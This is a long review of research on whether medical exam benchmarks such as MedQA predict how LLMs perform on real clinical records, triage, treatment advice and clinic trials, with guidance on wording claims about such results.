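The last column is between 1 and 14 points higher than the column before it, but it would be close to 100% if MedQA predicted clinical decisions perfectly. Alaa and colleagues call this little improvement, which is fair for GPT-4 but slightly understates the gains for Orpomed and Biomerge. MedQA fails more clearly to predict the order of the models. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the real cases, and the rank correlation across all seven is roughly zero.

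This is weak evidence, and Alaa and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have nothing to do with medicine. Excluding GPT-4 raises the rank correlation only to about 0.1, but six models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The matching was also loose. A question might ask which drug to start in an emergency, while the matched patient had taken that drug for years. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that their matching rule may not be the best measure of clinical similarity.

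Their check of MedQA's content is more convincing. Compared with real notes, MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The notes also contain far more medical concepts than the exam cases do, and many of these concepts are irrelevant to the decision.

### What 702 results show

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, measured the link on a much larger scale. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies, each comparing at least three models on a medical task. For each task, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

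MedQA had the highest correlation of the 15, at 0.59. Kim and Yoon also report a Kendall's tau of 0.52, which means that in about 76 of every 100 pairs of models, the one with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task, compared with 50 expected by chance.

Much of the link between exam scores and clinical performance may have little to do with medicine. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, and scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, had a correlation of 0.52. MedQA predicts clinical performance only slightly better than GSM8K does. The most likely explanation is that generally stronger models do better at nearly everything.

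The link also depends heavily on the task.

| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management of a patient | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |

Kim and Yoon overstate these results by describing them as real-world clinical performance. Two thirds of the 702 results came from multiple-choice tests, and 39% came from board exams or quizzes. MedQA scores correlated more strongly with board exam results (0.76) than with results on written patient cases (0.54). The overall correlation of 0.59 is therefore partly between one exam and another, and the correlation with hospital work is probably weaker.

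On the other hand, some of the study's weaknesses made its measurements noisy, which tends to hide part of a real link. The average task had results for only 3.6 models, and with three models a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there are ties. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically, because nobody had published them.

The study included models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, but none of the newer models trained to reason at length. Predicting which of two models will do better is easier when one is weak and the other strong than when both are strong. The best models now have nearly identical MedQA scores, so the scores are little help in predicting which would do better in a clinic.

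### Exam models meet MIMIC patients

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of research that grew up around MIMIC and MedQA. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, they took models that did well on licensing exams and tested them on real patient records from MIMIC-IV. The results are now dated because all five models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The team could not test GPT-4 or Google's Med-PaLM because the data agreement did not allow them to send MIMIC records to outside companies. Researchers still use the study's design.

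The team selected 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis) or colon (diverticulitis). The model first received the patient's history. It could then request a physical examination, particular blood tests or a scan, and receive the real findings from the record, before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In an easier version of the test, the model received all the relevant findings at once.

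Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients in the easier version of the test. Three doctors training in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. On average, the models scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis but did worse on cholecystitis and diverticulitis. Meditron, for example, diagnosed most cholecystitis patients with "gallstones" and did not mention the inflammation.

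Three models could also take the harder version, and all of them did worse when they had to ask for the findings.

| Model | Given all the findings | Had to ask for them |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |

A multiple-choice exam would not reveal many of the mistakes. WizardLM requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although every guideline calls for one. When Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat blood results with their normal ranges, it identified only 26.5% of the low results as low. Its score for diagnosing pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it was given only the history and laboratory results instead of all the information. Changing the order of the findings changed that score by up to 18 points.

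The models gave good treatment advice in routine cases and poor advice in serious ones. When Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed appendicitis in patients whose appendix had been removed, it recommended the operation 97.5% of the time. But the models rarely recommended removing part of the colon when it had perforated.

The test was easier than working in an emergency department in some ways. Every patient had one of four diseases, and doctors had already diagnosed it. The history came from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known, so it may emphasise the details that turned out to matter. Hager and colleagues dropped patients whose history named the disease, hid other mentions of the diagnosis and left out the radiologists' conclusions. Even so, 83% of the scan reports for appendicitis described an enlarged, dilated or fluid-filled appendix.

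### Newer models on the same kind of patient

Later models do much better. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports a test on 599 MIMIC-IV patients with the same four diseases. The system, which a hospital can run on its own computers, tried each case once and got 111 wrong, an accuracy of about 81%. It diagnosed 96% of the appendicitis cases correctly, but only 70% to 73% of the cases of each other disease. Three quarters of the wrong diagnoses were other acute abdominal conditions outside the four, so even the errors usually involved the right part of the body. Models have improved over three years, but they still diagnose appendicitis more accurately than the other three diseases.

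Hager is also the senior author of a larger successor, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026). It used LLMs and simple text rules to turn 300,720 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into tables, then used the tables to build a new test with 10,000 patients and 19 diseases. The model must request one specific thing at a time, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test, which can reveal heart damage. The larger models got 82% to 88% of the diagnoses right, and a very small one, Qwen3.5 2B, got 51%.

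The old and new percentages come from different patients, so they are not strictly comparable. But the newer test covers nearly five times as many diseases and provides less information per request, so the models must have improved a great deal. The 2024 study concluded that LLMs were unfit to make such decisions alone, but it tested models that few people would now choose, so it cannot be used as evidence about current ones.

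A score of 88% is also close to the 87.5% to 92.5% that doctors achieved in the 2024 study, although the doctors had different cases and could see all the findings. Schwethelm and colleagues selected patients whose records held enough evidence for a diagnosis, for example by requiring an electrocardiogram where the disease called for one, whereas some patients on an ordinary ward lack the decisive test. They also warn that discharge summaries may leave out distracting observations, rival explanations and doubts that the doctors had at the time. A model that does well on these records may therefore do worse on the original cases.

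### From 92 to 44.8

Other researchers found a much larger gap between exams and clinical text. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the Mass General Brigham hospital group in Boston, uses tasks built from hospital records, published case reports and consultations between patients and doctors. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the team tested 95 models on it. The best scored as high as 92 on standard medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE. The tasks cover 14 specialties and nine languages, and include triage, diagnosis, prognosis, extracting information and assigning billing codes.

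The best model's score of 44.8% may be an average over many kinds of task. If so, the model could have done very well on some, badly on others and partly succeeded on the rest, and the article may be wrong to say that it handled fewer than half of the tasks.

Gong, Bang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. The reviewers conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness, and that hospitals should not yet let models work without human oversight.

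The review's figures are less solid than its conclusion suggests. Its ranges show the lowest and highest values from separate studies, which used different models and scoring methods. The 45% comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of 1,113 cases from leading medical journals. Journals tend to publish unusual patients, so these cases are probably much harder than typical clinic cases. The reviewers also could not find enough information to judge DiagnosisArena's methods. Some of their categories are odd, such as listing a Swedish licensing exam as a test of practice.

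### How much of the gap is weaker ability?

A model can score lower on a clinical benchmark because it is worse at the task, or because the benchmark is stricter or more unusual than an exam. Nobody seems to have measured these effects separately for BRIDGE, but other experiments suggest how large each might be.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| No lucky guesses | A model that scores 92% with four options, and guesses whenever it doesn't know, would know about 89% | 3 points |
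| No options to recognise | Models' MedQA scores without the options, in the experiment by Nananukul and Kejriwal | 18 points for the best model, 29 on average |
| Having to ask for findings | Hager's comparison on the same kinds of patient | 11 to 13 points, for models from 2023 |
| Wrong answer keys | MedCalc-Bench, where at least 27% of the answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate | Up to 27 points |

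These effect sizes come from different models and tests, so they shouldn't be added together. They do suggest that the lack of answer options could account for roughly half of BRIDGE's 47-point gap. That effect reflects the exam format more than clinical text, since answer options make any test easier. It still matters to a hospital, because clinicians have no list of four answers to choose from when they treat patients.

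The effect of strict marking is harder to measure. Suppose a patient's record should have ten billing codes, and a model finds nine of them and adds no wrong ones. It would score 90% if each correct code earned credit, but zero if only a perfect list counted. A human coder would need about a minute to add the missing code.

The third row is the clearest sign of weaker ability. Hager's team kept the diseases, models and marking the same, and mainly changed whether the model had to decide what to find out, a skill that exam questions do not test. Gong and colleagues cite a similar result from another team, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the model had to converse with a patient.

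A low percentage is also hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Doctors make mistakes on difficult cases, and even good ones may name the correct diagnosis only about half the time at the start of an emergency visit.

### A model against doctors on emergency cases

The strongest evidence that models can do clinical reasoning well comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Most of the study tests o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, on written cases. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model included the correct diagnosis in its list 78% of the time. Those cases are public, so it could have seen some of them in training, but its accuracy was 73.5% on cases published after its training data ended and 79.8% on earlier ones, a difference well within chance.

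In one experiment, o1-preview's median score was 89% on five cases about what to do next for a patient, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. On MedQA, the two models were only about six points apart when GPT-4 had the best prompting. Five cases are very few, but the size of the gap suggests that strong models with similar exam scores can differ greatly on other tasks. But on six other cases, which their owners had never released to the public, o1-preview's median was 97% and GPT-4's was 92%, which was not a significant difference.

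The last experiment used 76 real patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 and two experienced physicians the notes available at three points in each visit and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
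|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 got 51 patients right, against 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission, where it got two more patients right than the better physician.

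The experiment avoids several of the problems with exam questions. It gave no answer options, and it used the staff's notes without tidying them. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that the team drew the patients at random from a two-week period. Two other physicians determined each patient's true diagnosis from the full record, including later visits. They then graded the lists, which a program had put into the same format, and could rarely tell which ones came from a model.

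According to the same account, the notes at the second and third points included the treating doctors' own reasoning, and at admission they included the doctors' assessment and plan, so the model and the two physicians were partly reading someone else's diagnosis. The triage result is the most informative because the notes at that point contained the least of the doctors' thinking. The model's lead over the better physician was also largest at triage.

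The study also has more ordinary weaknesses. Only two physicians took part, both internists rather than emergency physicians, and the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences. The patients all went on to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. This excludes people whom doctors sent home and those who went to surgeons, a group that would include most of Hager's appendicitis patients. The study took place only at the hospital that supplied MIMIC, so it adds no evidence about other hospitals.

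Diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors are often more concerned with who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the press release too optimistic for saying the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The model gave second opinions on written notes and made no decisions about patients. The journal version dropped the word "superhuman" from the title, though it still reports that the model did better than the physicians.

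This does not contradict Hager's results, because Brodeur's team tested a later and much stronger model, allowed it up to five diagnoses instead of one, and gave it notes others had already collected.

### Newer tests and their faults

Benchmark makers have responded to the criticism of exams by building tests that look more like medical work. Gong and colleagues describe several.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Who checked it |
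|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (OpenAI) | Replies in 5,000 conversations with patients or health workers | 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote the marking criteria |
| MedAgentBench | Carries out 300 tasks in a simulated records system built from Stanford Hospital data | Licensed physicians |
| MedHELM | Takes 35 separate benchmarks that cover 121 kinds of clinical task | 29 clinicians |

HealthBench and MedAgentBench are closer to what people want models to do, but a more realistic task does not guarantee a valid score. In the review, models scored 60% on HealthBench and 70% on MedAgentBench. The HealthBench score reflects how well replies met the physicians' criteria, so it is more like an essay grade than the share of patients treated correctly. The MedAgentBench score is the share of tasks completed. Because the two scores measure different things, they don't show that models are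 better with records than with conversations.

Physicians created the conversations in HealthBench, and real patients may be vaguer or leave out important facts. MedAgentBench uses real records, but it shares MIMIC's weakness that they all come from one hospital.

Tests other than exams can also have wrong answers in their answer keys. MedCalc-Bench has so many that a model that did every calculation correctly could score no more than about 73%. A developer who saw that score might spend months trying to fix a model that was already calculating correctly.

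Many tests also don't measure the ability to recognize when there isn't enough information to decide, which doctors need daily. Gong and colleagues found only three knowledge benchmarks that ever accept "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run models on both a public benchmark and their own patient records, then publish only how well the benchmark scores predicted performance on those records. The records would not have to leave the hospital, which would avoid most of the privacy restrictions that limit MIMIC. Developers could then favour the benchmarks that the most hospitals had confirmed. The plan depends on hospitals being willing to do the work, and a benchmark that predicts well in Boston may not do so in Dresden. But it would show people choosing a model whether its benchmark score had predicted performance at a hospital like theirs,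 which a MedQA score alone does not.

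## What happens when patients and clinicians use these systems?

People usually get less out of an LLM than its test scores suggest. In a British trial, models working alone named a relevant illness in 95% of written cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in at most about a third of them. Physicians write better treatment plans with an LLM's help, though they leave out much of its good advice. At clinics in Kenya, an LLM helped clinicians write better notes and plans, but a randomised trial with 9,691 patients did not show that fewer treatments failed. Several of these studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their results may understate what current models could do.

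### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors, about conditions ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to that choice.

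The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
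| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. All four groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so their own errors explain part of the shortfall on that question.

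The first loss in the table occurs between the participant and the model. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Models also gave different answers to similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

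The second loss, between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers, was at least as large. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants included one in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

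The models' MedQA scores did not predict this. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the same conditions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than its users' success rate at naming a condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on MedQA while its users scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. The comparison is rough because some conditions had very few questions (six for tinnitus).

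The team also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Their results also varied too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The team told each simulated patient that it had no medical knowledge, but this instruction does not remove what the model has learned. Simulated patients probably also describe their symptoms more completely than people do and recognise a good suggestion more easily.

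The participants were not ill and received £2.25 for taking part, so real patients might try harder or panic. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. A newer model could recover some of the missing information by asking better questions, but it would still have to present its answer so that people can tell which condition is likely.

### How urgent is it?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. A few weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it does triage, which means deciding how soon a patient needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 scenarios and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels,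 from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the true emergencies (33 of 64 responses) as less urgent than they were. The 64 responses came from only four scenarios, which described two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 51.6% therefore applies to emergencies that are still developing and isn't the share of all emergencies that the product misses.

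ChatGPT Health also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely manage at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. Its banner for people in a suicidal crisis appeared unpredictably. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 versions with normal results.

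In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, the search tool for doctors. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, or about 8 of 64, and over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases. It missed emergencies only in the versions without laboratory results or vital signs. Patients at home usually lack those measurements, which doctors usually have, so the tool might do worse if patients used it.

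Fraile Navarro (a physician and researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney), Sheng and colleagues questioned the test itself in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The original prompt required the model to answer with a single letter and did not allow it to ask questions. The team gave the 60 scenarios to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each scenario, without the 16 variations.

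| Test on the four emergency scenarios | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 variations | 51.6% |
| OpenEvidence, all 16 variations | 12.5% |
| ChatGPT Health, basic version only | 1 of 4 |
| Six newer models, original prompt | 17% |
| Six newer models, patient's own style, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Six newer models, patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

In every case in the last row, the model told the patient to get care the same day. These cases look like failures because the scorers had to fit that advice into the level for "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of the free answers also listed the signs that would mean going to the emergency department at once. The safety of that advice for someone with a worsening asthma attack depends on whether they check for those signs, which a one-message test can't show.

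An earlier experiment by the same team suggested the opposite. On the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Both Claude models got all 25 right in either format. So the answer format can change the result a great deal, but not always in the same direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available where they worked, so they have not shown that its errors came from the format.

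Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a user could not have spotted the errors by asking the chatbot how sure it was.

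All these tests used written scenarios. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative, because real people leave out symptoms, as the participants in the Oxford trial did. But real people can answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow.

### Advice that leaves something out

Doctors ask LLMs for advice too. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with tests from 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues measured how much harm the advice could do if a doctor followed it exactly. Physicians built 100 new cases from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, changing details so that nobody could recognise the patients. They then made ten variants of each case by adding facts that should not alter the advice. The benchmark therefore has 1,100 tasks but only 100 separate cases, although Lazarus (2026), in the *Fortune*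 article *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, describes the tasks as 1,100 real clinical cases.

For each case, the team listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 (very harmful) to 9 (essential). This produced 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. A model could make an error of commission, by recommending something harmful, or an error of omission, by leaving out something the patient needed.

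Across 20 LLMs and four clinical search tools, advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, but Lazarus reports that they made up 76.6% of all harmful errors. Performance also fell when irrelevant details changed.

Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound. An LLM graded the answers and often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the missing items were advice to the patient or plans for follow-up, which a doctor replying to a colleague might also leave out. Wu and colleagues say the rates are not estimates of harm in real clinics. Still, omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete.

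The four clinical search tools, which look up medical sources before answering, did better than the general LLMs. According to Lazarus, Doximity's tool came first, and the chief executive of its rival OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had allowed a retest. The paper reports no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four tools, so first place would mean little.

The same paper includes a randomised experiment with 101 fully trained American physicians in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine or general practice. Each wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use ordinary references without AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. They scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

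Physicians gained modestly from using AI and still scored below the best LLMs working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, and those 72 averaged 1.8 messages per case. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested, but they also included good actions it had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the assistant. That is a calculation after the fact, and a doctor in a clinic would have to decide which suggestions to trust.

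Physicians who used AI did much better than those who did not, but this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because more careful physicians may have been more likely to use AI. The experiment assessed written plans that did not affect any patient's care. Wu and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because it performed best with their prompt in April 2026. They have since scored GPT-5.5 on the benchmark, but the randomised part used only GPT-5.4.

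### Trials in working clinics

Studies that follow real patients are rare. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a systematic review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

Two large studies took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its records system. As the clinical officer fills in the record, GPT-4o checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red alert before going on, but can ignore its advice.

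Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

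Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits that started with a red alert, before the clinician had seen the advice on that visit, fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper, so both had an interest in the result. The physicians judged the care from the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

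Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, also using GPT-4o, at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

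Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

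The adjusted result was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a sizeable relative benefit or with none. The absolute benefit is at best about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and they estimate that detecting modest changes in rare events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

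The other measures were more encouraging. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinical officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times higher for each. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, and running the model cost about 4 cents. The reviewers found no harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

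Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The unused advice may partly explain the weak effect on patients, and it matches what happened with the American physicians.

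Penda already had regular audits and good records, so it had less room to improve than an ordinary clinic. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, but the trial did not test any.

### Chatbots that talk to patients

Google tested a conversational system called AMIE with 98 real patients of a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment, and it suggested possible diagnoses. These matched the final diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) concludes that AMIE's lists of diagnoses and its plans were similar in overall quality to those of the patients' own doctors, although AMIE could not see the medical records.

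According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat patients had with Google's AMIE and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study. It had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the chats improved anyone's care. It could also easily have missed a rare danger, since one that arises once in 100 conversations would have about a 37% chance of not appearing among 98 patients.

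Google's next study, described in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), was randomised and ran through the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It tested whether a specially designed LLM agent prepares patients for appointments better than a plain LLM chatbot. All three groups used an LLM, so the study can show which design is better but not whether patients do better with an LLM than without one.

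A smaller trial in South Korea did compare chatbots with standard care. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, gave dialysis patients standard care alone, a general chatbot based on GPT-4o, or a version that used their own clinical data. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about drugs and diet than those with the general one. They also reported fewer than patients with standard care alone, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 42 patients finished the trial, 14 in each group.

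The clearest benefit to patients comes from mental health. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among people who used a generative AI chatbot than among people on a waiting list. The trial measured patients' own symptoms rather than scoring a written plan. But people on a waiting list get no attention and know they are not being treated, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from what the chatbot said, or how the chatbot would compare with a human therapist.

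## How should claims based on these datasets be worded and checked?

A claim based on MIMIC-III or MedQA should state which patients or questions the test used, which years they came from, how a competing approach did on the same test, and which uses the test did not cover. Before a hospital relies on a model, someone also has to test it on other patients, on live data and with the people who will use it. The main AI rules on representative data for medical devices are not yet binding in the United States or the European Union.

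### Two claims, rewritten

A paper or press release might say:

> The model predicts death in intensive care.

The study by Nestor and colleagues would support this instead:

> A random forest used the first 24 hours of data from patients over 15 who spent at least 36 hours in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Retrained every year, it ranked later patients by their risk of dying in the unit, with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression. The study did not test the model at another hospital or show its predictions to doctors.

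"Predicts" suggests a forecast about a current patient, but these patients had left or died years earlier. It also suggests that the model can identify who will die, when it only ranks patients by risk. The 36-hour minimum excludes anyone who died on the first day, and doctors would particularly want a warning about those patients.

The second claim usually rests on a MedQA score:

> The model performs at expert level.

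The September 2026 experiment by Nananukul and Kejriwal would support something like this:

> Given four options for each question, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the recorded answer to 94.7% of the 1,273 English test questions in MedQA, which has been public since 2020. Human experts had scored 87% in earlier research. Without the options, the model scored 76.5%. The test involved no patients, images or conversations.

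Here "expert" does most of the damage, because readers think of everything an expert does and the test covers one small part of it.

These versions are too long for a headline, but short claims can be accurate, such as "A model ranked one hospital's past patients by risk of death better than logistic regression" or "A model got 95% on a public set of medical exam questions". The hospital and the type of test should be the last details cut.

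Companies notice these problems more readily in other people's results than in their own. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general LLMs beat specialist tools, including OpenEvidence, on popular medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence objected that the questions had contaminated the general models' training data. MedQA is also public, so the same objection applies to the general models in OpenEvidence's own comparison on 660 MedQA questions, and possibly to Darwin.

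### From a dataset to a patient

Each of the following steps can reveal a problem that the earlier ones cannot.

| Step | Question it answers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Check for leakage and contamination | Did the model earn its score with information it would have in real use? | A model "predicted" deaths from billing codes written afterwards |
| External validation | Does it work on patients from somewhere else? | The best sepsis programs in a competition did worse than no program at a third hospital system |
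| Silent run | Does it work on this hospital's data as they arrive? | Medication histories reached a Michigan model too late |
| Trial with users | Do people decide better with it, and do patients benefit? | Chatbots named relevant illnesses far more often alone than their users did |
| Monitoring | Does it still work after something changes? | New charting software changed the codes for a model's inputs |

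The steps need some adapting for LLMs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) warns that benchmarks built from academic material may already be in a model's training data and can create an illusion of progress. Outsiders can rarely search that data, so the safest check is to test the model on an exam published after its release. A hospital can use its own past cases for external validation.

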